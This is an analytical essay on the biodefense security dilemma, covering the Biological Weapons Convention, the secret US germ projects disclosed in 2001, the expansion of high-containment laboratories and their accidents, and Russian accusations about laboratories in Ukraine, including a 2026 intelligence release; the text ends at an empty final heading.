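# The biodefense security dilemma: when defensive biological research looks like a weapons programme

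## Why can defensive biological research look like preparation for attack?

Biodefense covers the vaccines, drugs, detectors, protective equipment and research that a state uses to prevent or limit harm from biological attack. Much of this work needs the same pathogens, equipment and skills as work on biological weapons. When one state expands its biodefense, its rivals may be unable to tell what the new laboratories are for, and may start or keep weapons programmes in response. Scholars call this a security dilemma. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz (2004), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, applied the idea to biodefense a little over two years after anthrax spores mailed to American media outlets and Senate offices killed five people. He wants more biodefense, with enough openness that other states do not mistake it for a weapons programme. Other authors also worry about accidents and thefts,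 a separate problem that people often confuse with the security dilemma.

### The security dilemma

John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He wrote that groups living side by side with no authority above them must each worry about attack, so each tries to gain power. That makes the others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst, and the cycle repeats even if nobody wants a war.

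Robert Jervis made the idea more exact in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma is a situation in which steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, so that they respond in kind. Jervis contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without making the neighbours less safe. Britain, however, needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and the same ships could raid any coast or cut off any colony, whatever British ministers intended.

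Jervis then identified two variables that affect how severe the dilemma is. One is the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy or cheap it is to attack compared with defending against that attack. Part of his test is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar a rival spends on attacking forces. A hypothetical example shows how this ratio affects whether an arms race levels off. If each side can restore its safety by spending half of what the other has just added, an extra $100 million leads to a response of $50 million, then $25 million, and the total never exceeds $200 million. If each side must spend one and a half times as much, the increases go from $100 million to $150 million to $225 million and keep growing.

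The other variable is distinguishability, or how well an outsider can tell defensive capabilities from offensive ones. Jervis's main example is nuclear missiles. Land-based missiles can destroy other land-based missiles, so each side has to watch the other's numbers. Missiles on submarines do little to help a state find its rival's submarines, so it can build more of these missiles without threatening the rival's ability to retaliate. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

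| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot tell offensive from defensive capabilities | "Doubly dangerous": states that want only safety buy the same arms as aggressors, and arms races are likely | The dilemma exists, but peaceful states can often find compatible ways of staying safe |
| Outsiders can tell them apart | No security dilemma, though aggression remains possible; a state preparing to attack gives warning | "Doubly stable": states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

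Jervis did not think any historical case fully matched the doubly dangerous one. Europe before 1914 came closest, and part of the trouble there was that generals and ministers thought attack had a big advantage. Trench warfare soon showed that they were wrong. At least in the short run, the dilemma depends on what governments believe about the balance between attack and defence.

### Why biology falls in the worst case

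Koblentz argues, largely from evidence about cost and time, that biological warfare strongly favours the attacker. A new biodefense vaccine typically takes eight to ten years to develop, while turning a pathogen into a weapon takes two or three. The vaccine also costs $300–400 million, one and a half to four times the $100–200 million that the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated Iraq's whole biological weapons programme cost. The Pentagon had spent more than $250 million over six years on vaccinating its forces against anthrax, but by January 2003 only 83,000 of 2.4 million service members had completed the course.

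He also repeats a 1969 United Nations estimate that causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre cost about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons and $1 with biological weapons. The method behind these figures is unknown, as he notes, so they deserve very little weight.

Koblentz calls the cost comparisons "somewhat crude". The vaccine price is for a product fit to give to large numbers of healthy people, whereas the Iraqi sum bought weapons that Iraq never used. Vaccines are also only one kind of defence. Filtering the air in buildings protects against many agents at once, and some diseases can be treated in the days between infection and illness. Koblentz mentions both, and he leaves open whether advances in biotechnology will end up helping the attacker or the defender. In a review of *Living Weapons*, Koblentz's later book, Matthew Sprinkel (2015) asks why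 an attacker depends so heavily on surprise if defence is so hard. He answers that it depends on the agent and on how well the defender knows it, which seems right.

Jervis and Koblentz mean different things when they say that attack has the advantage. For Jervis, it is easier to destroy an army and take its territory than to defend one's own. For Koblentz, it is easier to cause casualties with disease than to protect people from it. A biological attack does not capture territory, and a first strike would not reliably disarm the victim, so some of the pressure to attack first that Jervis describes may not carry over to biological weapons, though the pressure to join an arms race plausibly does.

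The case is stronger on distinguishability. Koblentz writes that the capabilities needed to research, produce and test biological weapons are virtually identical to those used in defensive programmes and legitimate civilian work. Because attack has the advantage and outsiders cannot easily tell offensive work from defensive work, biological weapons fall in the doubly dangerous cell of the table.

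### What the treaty bans and what it allows

The law does not make defensive research easier to tell apart from preparation for attack. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but allows protective and peaceful work. It has 189 member states, according to the UN disarmament office's web page *Biological Weapons Convention*.

Members make their central promise in Article I, which the National Academies Press reprints. They undertake never to make, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of a type or in a quantity that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same promise covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

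The ban therefore depends on purpose. The same dangerous samples can be legal if their owner wants to make a vaccine and illegal if the owner wants to make a weapon. The wording on types and quantities gives outsiders some help in judging purpose, because a very large stock would be hard to explain as vaccine work. But Koblentz points out that modern biotechnology has made large dedicated plants and bulk stockpiles unnecessary, so a state violating the ban may never have either one to give outsiders evidence. He adds that the BWC does not prohibit research on agents or define "research", "protective" or "peaceful".

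The BWC also has no verification system. Negotiators tried to write a protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks stopped in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. American officials said the proposed inspections were too weak to catch secret weapons work yet intrusive enough to expose commercial and classified information. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance.

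Threat assessment research is the hardest kind of defensive work to judge by its purpose. It explores what an attacker could do, sometimes by making or testing a possible weapon on a small scale. The rationale is that defenders need to understand an attack before it happens. Jervis described much the same problem with submarines. A state that wants to protect its missile submarines may study submarine-hunting to find out what the enemy could do, and in the process it learns how to hunt the enemy's submarines.

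High-containment laboratories are also ambiguous. They operate at biosafety level 3 or 4 (BSL-3 or BSL-4), the two strictest of the four levels of laboratory precaution, which are meant for work with dangerous pathogens. A team making a vaccine against such a pathogen may need one, but so may a weapons team, to avoid infecting its own members.

### From a laboratory to a rival's weapons programme

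Defensive research can lead to a rival's weapons programme only through a series of steps. The first is that defensive and offensive work require overlapping capabilities, which makes honest and dishonest programmes look alike. A state hiding a weapons programme can describe its work with dangerous pathogens as biodefense. Because some states might do this, an honest state that describes its work the same way reassures others less than it should.

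Secrecy removes evidence that might show whether research is defensive. Some secrecy is legitimate, because a published list of weaknesses would help an attacker. In 1970, shortly after giving up its own biological weapons, the US government committed to running its defensive programme as openly as possible, but it decided that threat assessments, studies of vulnerability and the performance of detectors might have to stay classified. Governments are therefore most likely to hide the work that would look most alarming if revealed, as some secret American projects did when they came out in 2001.

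Outsiders fall back on intelligence, which has a bad record on biological weapons programmes. During the Cold War the United States knew little about the Soviet programme, and after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, British and American analysts doubled their estimate of the number of Soviet facilities. In Iraq the United States missed the main production plant before the 1991 war, then overestimated the programme before the 2003 invasion. In an essay for the website Rorotoko, Koblentz writes that every American allegation about Iraqi biological weapons activity before that invasion turned out to be wrong. These are mostly Western mistakes about other countries, and the dilemma depends on other countries misjudging the West, but their agencies are unlikely to find such programmes much easier to assess.

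In his doctoral dissertation, also titled *Pathogens as weapons*, Koblentz says that flawed intelligence assessments may lead to worst-case planning and overreaction, or else to complacency. Only worst-case planning feeds the security dilemma. In the Second World War, for example, Allied fear of a German biological weapons programme spurred crash programmes that included offensive weapons, although Hitler had forbidden Germany to develop any. This case shows that bad intelligence can lead to real weapons. It doesn't show that defensive research can cause the initial alarm, because the Allies feared a weapons programme and had not misread a vaccine laboratory.

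Koblentz writes that offensive and defensive activities look so similar that assuming the worst when intelligence is uncertain could produce a security dilemma in which "states take actions to improve their own defense that inadvertently threaten other states". As national biodefense programmes grow in number and size, others may see them as a threat, "providing a justification for initiating or continuing a biological weapons program".

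A government can cite a rival's biodefense to justify weapons it wanted anyway, and Koblentz warns in the same article that states have an incentive to present their programmes as provoked by others. Iraq did so in 1995, when it said that its chemical and biological weapons were for deterrence. UN inspectors found evidence that it had also planned to use them in surprise attacks.

The security dilemma is most tragic when both sides would be content with the status quo. But Koblentz argues that biological weapons appeal mainly to dissatisfied states that want to change it, and that they make poor deterrents because they depend on secrecy and surprise. If he is right, a frightened but peaceful state has little reason to respond to a rival's biodefense by developing biological weapons. It might expand its own biodefense or turn to other weapons instead. His argument for a security dilemma can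 still hold if the rivals most likely to respond are already hostile or already have a weapons programme, but then the dilemma applies to fewer countries than the general theory suggests.

### "Multiuse", and the stronger claim

In *Living Weapons*, Koblentz (2009) replaced the term "dual-use" with "multiuse" to describe biotechnology that serves civilian, defensive and offensive purposes at once. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Discombobulation* (2009) quotes his explanation that the line between military and civilian applications has blurred because civilian institutions now do defensive research and armed forces are interested in biotechnology for energy, materials and medicine.

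"Multiuse" is a more useful term than "dual-use", which distinguishes civilian from military work. The BWC instead distinguishes defence from offence, so it permits a military vaccine programme but prohibits a weapons programme in a civilian institute. "Multiuse" at least draws attention to that distinction. Koblentz says the overlap between these activities weakens verification, makes it harder for civilian leaders to oversee programmes and confuses threat assessment.

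David Malet and Rogers (2010), in *Biological Weapons and Security Dilemmas*, go a good deal further. Malet, a political scientist, and Herman Rogers, then a student at the same university, argue that American biodefense itself breeds the threats it is supposed to meet. They describe three routes:

- Rival governments read continuing defensive research as a threat and want unconventional weapons of their own.
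- Private firms and contractors get access to sensitive material without adequate security checks.
- Material and expertise leak out of government laboratories.

They write that America's preoccupation with biological threats looks set to become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Their main example is the 2001 anthrax letters, for which the FBI named Bruce Ivins, a researcher in the Defense Department's laboratories, as the sole perpetrator.

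The article is a polemic and overstates its case in places. Malet and Rogers say that adequate defences require someone to create and test offensive weapons first. That may be true of some threat assessment research, but a vaccine developer normally needs the pathogen, not a weapon made from it. If the FBI was right, the Ivins case does show that a defensive programme can supply an attacker, though we can't judge from one case how often that will happen. Talk about the threat can also encourage attackers, without anything leaving a laboratory. Malet and Rogers quote al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri, who said that his group noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept worrying aloud about how simple they were to make.

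Malet and Rogers combine two arguments. The first, the signalling argument, is that defensive work frightens rivals into arming. Koblentz's statement of the dilemma is an argument of this kind. So is that of the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg, who argues, according to a review in Issues in Science and Technology, that the expansion of American biodefense research may motivate other nations to pursue weapons. The second, the accident argument, is that more laboratories, staff and samples mean more chances of an escape, a theft or an attack by an insider. The difference matters for policy because a laboratory can be completely open to foreign visitors and still have a leak, or have a perfect safety record and still frighten other countries.

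### How much should a rival worry? An invented example

For the signalling argument, basic probability helps to show which kinds of work should alarm a rival. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a state's biological programme is offensive and a 90% chance that it is defensive. When new evidence arrives, the rival can use Bayes' rule to revise that belief. The rival multiplies each probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then divides the offensive result by the sum of the two results to get the revised probability that the programme is offensive.

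First the rival learns of an ordinary vaccine laboratory. A state with offensive intent would probably have one (90%), but so would a state with defensive intent (80%). The calculation is

0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.09 / 0.81 ≈ 11%.

The rival has learned almost nothing. Now suppose that it had instead discovered a secret production test, in which the state tried out how a weapon agent might be made. Say that an offensive state would do this 90% of the time and a defensive state, as threat assessment research, 30% of the time:

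0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 25%.

How far the rival's belief moves depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods. Ten vaccine laboratories would move it as far as a single secret test does, but only if each counted as independent evidence. In practice they would not, since a state that builds one laboratory for defence may well build several. Part of the test's effect also comes from its secrecy. If the state had announced the same test beforehand and let foreign scientists watch, the rival might judge that offensive and defensive states were equally likely to do this, perhaps 30% in each case, and its belief would stay at 10%.

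So Koblentz writes of biodefense programmes growing in number and size, but the kind of work and its secrecy probably matter more than its volume. Volume would become informative if it far exceeded what defence could plausibly need. The rival's initial suspicion also matters. A rival that already put the chance of offensive intent at 50% would raise it to 75% after the secret test. A government that plans for the worst case may not revise its beliefs this way at all. It asks what would happen if the programme were offensive, and may start preparing for that after seeing only the vaccine laboratory, when the chance is still 11%.

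## What did the United States build after 2001, and what risks came with it?

One week before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly been running three projects that together covered the main stages of making a biological weapon (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*). Work of this kind should alarm a rival most, though officials said its purpose was to understand what an enemy could do.

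### Three secret projects

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran Project Clear Vision from 1997 to 2000. It feared that small Soviet-designed germ bombs were on sale abroad, and it had reports that at least one country wanted to buy some. When its spies could not find one, the agency had a replica made and tested at Battelle, a military contractor, to see how well it scattered its contents. The tests used harmless material. Intelligence officials said the replica lacked a fuse and other parts needed for a working bomb.

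In Project Bacchus, the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency tested whether a terrorist could assemble a production plant from ordinary commercial equipment without any government noticing. It built such a plant in the Nevada desert and used it to make harmless substitutes for anthrax. Koblentz gives the cost as $1.6 million, about a sixth of what a congressional research office had estimated for a simple plant.

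Under Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate an anthrax strain engineered by Russian scientists, who had reported that it defeated their own vaccine in animals. The Pentagon was vaccinating its troops and wanted to know whether the American vaccine would work against the strain. Russia had promised a sample but never sent it. The security scholar Christian Enemark, in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, writes as though the Americans had already made the strain. But according to Brugger, in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, a Pentagon spokeswoman said on the day the story broke that work had not yet begun.

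President Clinton took a close interest in germ weapons, but officials told Miller and colleagues that nobody had briefed him on the projects. The Pentagon did not report the Nevada plant to the White House, and White House staff learned of the replica bomb only after the CIA had started work on it. The CIA said it had informed National Security Council staff and the relevant congressional committees. Other governments did not know about the projects, which the United States left out of its confidence-building measures, the yearly declarations that BWC members make about their laboratories and defence programmes. The United States had long presented its declarations as the standard for others. Officials also said that protecting such secrets was a significant reason the United States rejected the draft verification protocol that summer, but the Pentagon denied this.

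The replica bomb caused most of the legal trouble. The BWC's ban on agents depends on their purpose, but its ban on weapons and means of delivery contains no exception for protective work. Lawyers at the CIA and the White House concluded that the project was legal because its intent was defensive. A State Department official replied that the treaty barred even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. Enemark also reads the treaty strictly. It refers to devices "designed" for hostile use, so he thinks legality depends on how the object was built rather than how its builders intend to use it. A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. If a defensive purpose were enough to make such devices legal, any country could build every component of a weapon and call the work research.

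That is the better reading of the text, but it may not settle the case, because a model that cannot work as a bomb is arguably not a weapon. Enemark cites James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, for the view that the BWC never allowed countries to develop delivery devices for defence. But Leonard told the New York Times that research on munitions could be justified, depending on the details, and he called the secret work "foolish, but not illegal". He objected mainly to the secrecy. The American statute may have added to the confusion because, unlike the treaty, it exempts delivery systems meant for protective purposes.

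Enemark considers the Nevada plant legally doubtful and the anthrax plan the easiest of the three to defend, because the Russian strain was a known threat. Some American officials admitted that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done all three. A European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it much easier for other states to describe questionable work as biodefense. This risk is separate from frightening rivals. Once states without weapons programmes run secret production tests, discovering such a test is weaker evidence that a state is developing weapons.

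### The money and the laboratories

The anthrax letters began arriving within weeks of the story. They killed five people and infected another seventeen, and Congress responded by increasing funding for biodefense. Federal spending on civilian biodefense rose from $414 million in fiscal year 2001 to about $7.6 billion in 2005, though the second figure was a budget request when analysts first published it. Enemark puts the average for 2002 to 2005 at $5.4 billion a year. He says most of the work was clearly benign, such as detectors, hospital equipment, disease surveillance and training for emergency crews. A rival would therefore learn little about American intentions from the total.

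Project BioShield, which became law in 2004, funded government purchases of vaccines and drugs that companies had little reason to develop without a guaranteed buyer. Malet and Rogers write that the BioShield Act raised spending on biological defence by more than $50 billion. That figure is about nine times too high, since Congress had set aside roughly $5.6 billion for the programme over ten years. They took it from a book by Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester, and it looks like a total for all federal biodefense. At $5.4 billion a year, federal biodefense spending would pass $50 billion in a little over nine years.

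The most contentious new building was a far less expensive laboratory for the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), which the Department of Homeland Security created to study biological threats and trace attacks to their source. Construction began in 2006 at Fort Detrick, Maryland, once the headquarters of the American biological weapons programme. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007) puts the cost at $141 million. The department could have the entire building certified for the most secret intelligence work, and it expected more than 95% of the roughly 120 staff to need top-secret clearance eventually. It chose an arm of Battelle, the contractor that had tested the replica bomb, to run the center.

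Universities, states and companies were building laboratories too. Manuel (2008), in *Oversight Without Obstruction*, cites counts by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Before 1990 the United States had two BSL-4 laboratories, one at Fort Detrick and one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. Three more had opened by 2000, and by 2008 another ten were complete, under construction or planned, which would bring the total to fifteen.

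BSL-3 laboratories are much more common. The GAO counted 1,356 registered to work with "select agents", a federal list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. Nobody knew how many others there were, because laboratories that handled no listed agents did not have to register. Biodefense accounts for only part of the growth. States also wanted to diagnose outbreaks themselves, and *Grand challenge in biosafety and biosecurity* (Morse, 2025) attributes a further increase worldwide to diseases such as Ebola, Zika and COVID-19.

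### Should defenders make the threat themselves?

American policy on threat assessment research was vague from the beginning. When President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, issued a memorandum that allowed research into offensive matters where defence required it, but did not specify which research that was. A second White House memorandum, in 1975, permitted studies of vulnerability but did not mention creating new pathogens or techniques for turning them into weapons. In 1989 the commander of the Army's main biodefense laboratory told a Senate committee that the BWC prohibited research to make microbes more virulent, more stable or easier to spread.

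Fifteen years later, NBACC planned to work on the same subjects. In February 2004 its deputy director, George Korch, gave a talk whose slides listed the tasks of threat assessment as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel (2004) drew attention to the slides in *Biodefense crossing the line* and noted that the official link to them no longer worked. Enemark observes that a weapons programme would describe its functions in the same words. He also points to a 2005 report in which the State Department treated China's openly published research on airborne bacteria as relevant to an offensive programme.

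Jonathan Tucker (2004), in *Biological Threat Assessment*, argues that research of this kind gives a defender little useful information. He writes that al-Qaeda's efforts were crude and limited to standard agents. A scientist who tries to invent an enemy's next weapon is also likely to assume that the enemy would approach the problem as he does, an error called mirror-imaging. Meanwhile, rivals may fear an American breakthrough and start similar programmes, which could begin as defensive and become offensive. Tucker's point about terrorists has weakened with time. Morse quotes a 2018 National Academies report that newer biological techniques widen the range of people who could make such weapons. But better techniques do not prevent mirror-imaging, and they make a correct guess less likely because they increase the number of possible threats.

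Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, justify the work as a way to decide which threats to defend against. Intelligence about biological threats is often late or unclear, and the number of conceivable threats keeps growing, so they want experimental data to show which dangers are real. Vaccines are slow and expensive to develop, so a government does need a way to choose. But this is a better argument for testing threats that someone already possesses than for inventing new ones. If an invented pathogen defeats a vaccine, planners still do not know whether any enemy will make it.

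In 2003, government-funded scientists at Saint Louis University repeated a published experiment that had made an animal virus more dangerous, and they found drugs that worked against it in mice. This work responded to a danger already described in print. Enemark reports that they later made the same kind of change to a related virus that can infect people. That created a virus that, as far as anyone knew, no enemy had.

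The two camps disagreed less on this point than it seemed. Gerald Parker, who directed the threat research office at the Department of Homeland Security, said that NBACC would not make pathogens more harmful for "what-if" studies, but might have to evaluate such a pathogen if validated information indicated that someone else had already made one. Tucker would also allow tests of existing drugs and vaccines against pathogens that other countries had engineered, if the president approved each study.

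They disagreed about who should review the research. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials inside the department review every NBACC project for compliance with the BWC before it begins, and the secretary decides if they cannot agree. Tucker thinks lawyers in an agency with a budget at stake will be pressured to find loopholes, so he wants a board drawn from several departments. The government set up a new advisory board on biosecurity, but its remit excluded classified research. Even a good internal review would do little to ease the security dilemma, because foreign governments cannot see whether NBACC is following Parker's rule.

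### Insiders and accidents

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) built its scientific case against Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at Fort Detrick, largely on a genetic link between the spores in the 2001 letters and those in a flask he was responsible for. Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found the genetic link weaker than the Justice Department had suggested, and said the science alone could not establish where the spores came from.

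The doubts about Ivins matter less for policy than for the criminal case. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that the anthrax appears to have come from an American biodefense laboratory. If so, the attacker got it from the programme even if the FBI named the wrong person. Tucker, writing when the culprit was still unknown, thought trusted insiders were a bigger danger than burglars, because a culture fits in a small vial and background checks cannot catch everyone. By June 2004, more than 11,000 people had permission to work with select agents.

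Malet and Rogers's complaint about lax checks in private laboratories is too sweeping, since federal rules already required security checks on people with access to select agents. They also carelessly place the disappearance of frozen plague-infected mice at the University of Maryland, while the newspaper story they cite is about a university in New Jersey.

Tucker notes that the security controls introduced after 2001 to prevent theft also made biodefense laboratories less open to outsiders, just when other countries needed reassurance.

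Accidents have been more common than known thefts, but much less deadly than the 2001 anthrax letters. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from a pathogen she had neither permission nor training to handle. Manuel recounts that doctors did not confirm the infection until 62 days after the exposure, and that the university broke the law by not reporting it to the CDC. Malet and Rogers add that other staff there were infected with Q fever, another bacterial disease. In 2007 lightning knocked out the main and backup power at the CDC's new BSL-4 building in Atlanta, which shut down the system that keeps air flowing inwards. The building held no live pathogens at the time.

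The federal government's own laboratories later made more serious mistakes with anthrax. In June 2014 the CDC disclosed that one of its Atlanta laboratories had sent live bacteria to colleagues who thought the bacteria were dead and worked without adequate protection. Dozens of staff may have been exposed. In 2015 the Pentagon learned that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had for years been shipping live spores that were supposed to be dead to laboratories across the United States and abroad. Nobody fell ill in either case.

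In 2007 the GAO had warned that no single federal agency was responsible for tracking all the high-containment laboratories or the risks of building more. Experts had told it that every such laboratory carries some risk from human error, so the total risk would rise with the number of laboratories. Supporters of expansion accepted much of this. Gigi Kwik Gronvall, of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, told Congress that the country needed new laboratories to develop defences against biological weapons and emerging diseases. She also wanted more biosafety officers and a way for laboratories to share reports of their mistakes, as airlines do.

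### How the risk grows with the number of laboratories

The GAO's point about total risk can be put in a formula. Suppose that each laboratory has the same probability p of a serious escape in any one year, and that what happens in one laboratory or year does not affect any other. A laboratory then gets through a year safely with probability 1 − p. The probability that N laboratories all get through T years is (1 − p)^(NT), so the chance of at least one escape is

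1 − (1 − p)^(NT).

If p, the chance that a laboratory has an escape in a given year, were 0.1%, the chance of at least one escape in ten years would be 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%, with five laboratories and 1 − 0.999^150, or 13.9%, with fifteen. The laboratory counts match the BSL-4 totals for 2000 and for the expansion planned by 2008, but p is invented, so the percentages are not estimates of the actual American risk. To offset the growth and keep the risk at 4.9%, each of the fifteen laboratories would need to be three times as safe, with a p of about 0.033%.

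Some new laboratories may be that much safer, with modern buildings and better training, but others may be less safe if they hire staff faster than they can train them. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which they may not be. At Dugway, one unreliable procedure sent live spores to many laboratories. The risk of theft depends more on the number of people with access than on the number of buildings.

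The formula leaves out the size of an accident and the lives that defences may save. With the same invented p, ten extra laboratories would cause an average of 0.1 additional escapes over ten years (10 × 10 × 0.001). There would be a net saving of lives if the laboratories' vaccines, drugs and tests prevented more than a tenth as many deaths as an average escape causes. That would be easy if every accident were like the one at Texas A&M, but the average also includes the small chance that a contagious pathogen escapes and spreads. Morse lists the 1977 influenza outbreak among those that scientists have linked to a laboratory or suspect started in one.

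## Have rivals answered biodefense with weapons, and can openness prevent it?

The new laboratories and secret projects gave other governments reasons to worry, but a worried government does not always build weapons. Three things must be true before a historical case counts as the security dilemma at work:

- The first state's work was defensive.
- A rival sincerely took it for weapons work.
- The rival started, kept or enlarged its own weapons programme because of that belief.

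If the first state did have weapons, the case is an ordinary arms race. If the rival knew the first state had none, its accusation was a pretext. If the rival would have built the weapons anyway, its fear may have been real but did not change its decision.

### The Allies' fear of Germany

Britain, Canada and the United States began their wartime crash programmes partly because they feared a German one. Cross and Carus (2025) point out in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* that German work was not purely defensive, because the SS pursued biological weapons in defiance of Hitler's ban. But the German programme was much less advanced than the Allies believed. Western governments seem to have had no idea how big Japan's programme was, although Japan was the country that used biological weapons on a large scale, in China.

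The Allied fear looks sincere, though biodefense did not cause it. It is unclear how much the fear mattered. Cross and Carus argue that American officials used badly sourced reports about Germany to justify a programme, and that scientific advisers who saw disease as a new form of warfare also helped bring it about. Elsewhere in the same article, they write that the Allies organised their programmes to retaliate against a feared German attack. Both could be true if the scientists supplied the idea and fear of Germany secured the funding. Historians can't separate the two influences because they can only guess what Washington would have done without the German reports.

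### The Soviet expansion after 1972

The first condition holds much better for the Soviet Union. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and kept only defensive research. Both countries signed the BWC in 1972, and soon after, the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid a large new weapons programme.

Some Soviet officials seem to have misjudged the Americans. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head and later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe President Nixon's announcement. They assumed the Americans had hidden their programme better. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has reported that the FBI used double agents to persuade Moscow that secret weapons work continued. Where Soviet fear was sincere, deliberate deception contributed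 to it, along with any misreading of American biodefense.

The evidence for the third condition is weak. The Soviet programme was already more than 40 years old when the treaty opened for signature. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biologist, helped persuade the leadership that genetic engineering offered new kinds of weapon, and the programme's funding also revived a science that political interference had badly damaged. Suspicion of America probably made the expansion easier to defend inside the government, but the Soviet Union is unlikely to have stopped without it. Koblentz allows for a weaker effect, in which a rival's biodefense gives a state a reason to continue an existing programme. The Soviet record doesn't rule that out.

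Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had built a large weapons programme and said he had ordered it shut down. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military instead hid what was left from civilian leaders, and the government under Vladimir Putin later said that all the work had been defensive.

### Russia and the laboratories in Ukraine

After the Soviet collapse, the United States paid to secure and modernise laboratories in former Soviet republics, many of which held dangerous samples. Russia accepted such help for years. On 6 March 2022, ten days after invading Ukraine, Russia said its forces had uncovered traces of a military biological programme funded by the Pentagon. A Chinese spokesman soon backed the story, as the magazine Reason recounts.

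Russia then took the accusation through the BWC's procedures. In September 2022 it called a formal consultative meeting in Geneva under Article V, where the United States and Ukraine answered its questions and the members failed to agree on a conclusion. After the meeting, Russia became the first state to bring a complaint to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Only Russia and China voted for its proposal for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

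The work in Ukraine was protective, so the first condition holds. The second probably does not. Russia had inside knowledge of the American assistance programme, and it publicised its supposed discovery when it needed a justification for a war already under way. It had also made similar claims about an American-funded laboratory in Georgia, but did not take part when Georgia invited foreign experts to inspect it in 2018. Some Russian officers may well believe the accusations, as Alibek's colleagues once did, and the secret American projects of 2001 would have given them grounds for suspicion. But the government's campaign looks like a pretext.

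No public evidence shows that Russia changed its own programme because of laboratories in Ukraine. Russia is building a new BSL-4 laboratory at a military virology site. Pandora Report (2026), the newsletter of the university biodefense programme that Koblentz directs, lists this as part of Russia's modernisation of its chemical and biological weapons programmes. The Soviet record makes it reasonable to suspect that the laboratory will support weapons work. But the United States has BSL-4 laboratories at Fort Detrick, a military base where it once developed biological weapons, and expects other countries to accept that they are defensive.

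### The June 2026 release

On 12 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US Director of National Intelligence, revived the Russian story. In *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (ODNI, 2026), her office said it had evidence that the US had funded more than 120 biological laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine, and accused "powerful people" of covering it up. It said many of the laboratories had worked with dangerous pathogens, in some cases on gain-of-function research, which alters organisms in ways that may make them more harmful. It did not allege that any of the laboratories made weapons.

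The evidence consisted of four slides, which Pandora Report describes as a draft memo, an inaccurate map, and two slides of charts that drew on budget data and an American company's work. None came from a finished intelligence assessment. DisinfoWatch's *Tulsi Gabbard biolab report feeds Russian state anti Ukraine media narratives* describes one slide, titled "Ukraine: Over 40 Labs Built and Supported", that listed pathogens in storage.

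So the slides support the claim that the United States helped Ukrainian laboratories that kept dangerous samples. The Pentagon had published this four years earlier, in a fact sheet that put the total at 46 laboratories and health facilities and the cost at about $200 million since 2005. Raymond (2026), in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, found nothing in the slides about 120 laboratories in 30 countries or about gain-of-function research. Raymond also says there is nothing in them about American funding, which seems too strong if two of the slides used budget data.

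Russian state media treated the release as a confession. Sputnik's *Ukraine's Biolabs* (2026) said in its subtitle that a "Russian conspiracy theory" had become a fact acknowledged by American intelligence. The broadcaster RT added that some of the Ukrainian laboratories had done gain-of-function research, a claim that DisinfoWatch could not find in the slides either. In Pakistan, The Express Tribune's *Intel chief Tulsi Gabbard claims US ran 120 biolabs across 30 countries* (2026) said the news "lends credence" to Russia's claims.

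Fact-checkers replied that Russian outlets were conflating three things: laboratories that study disease, American help with their safety, and weapons production. Only the first two are real. Belarus Files' *Antifake / Factcheck 26 June* (2026) made the same point about a Belarusian television host who said the documents had proved his channel's 2022 claim that Ukraine was developing biological weapons. The documents do not support that claim. DisinfoWatch also noticed that one of Gabbard's own slides recorded Russia making such accusations without evidence.

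Macias (2026) reports in *Gabbard says declassified biolab records validate concerns previously dismissed as misinformation* that Gabbard's supporters say she was raising legitimate questions. One of her questions is legitimate, because laboratories in a war zone can leak if a shell hits them. The World Health Organization advised Ukraine in 2022 to destroy its most dangerous samples for that reason. But the risk of an accident has no bearing on whether anyone was making weapons.

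### The case against an arms race

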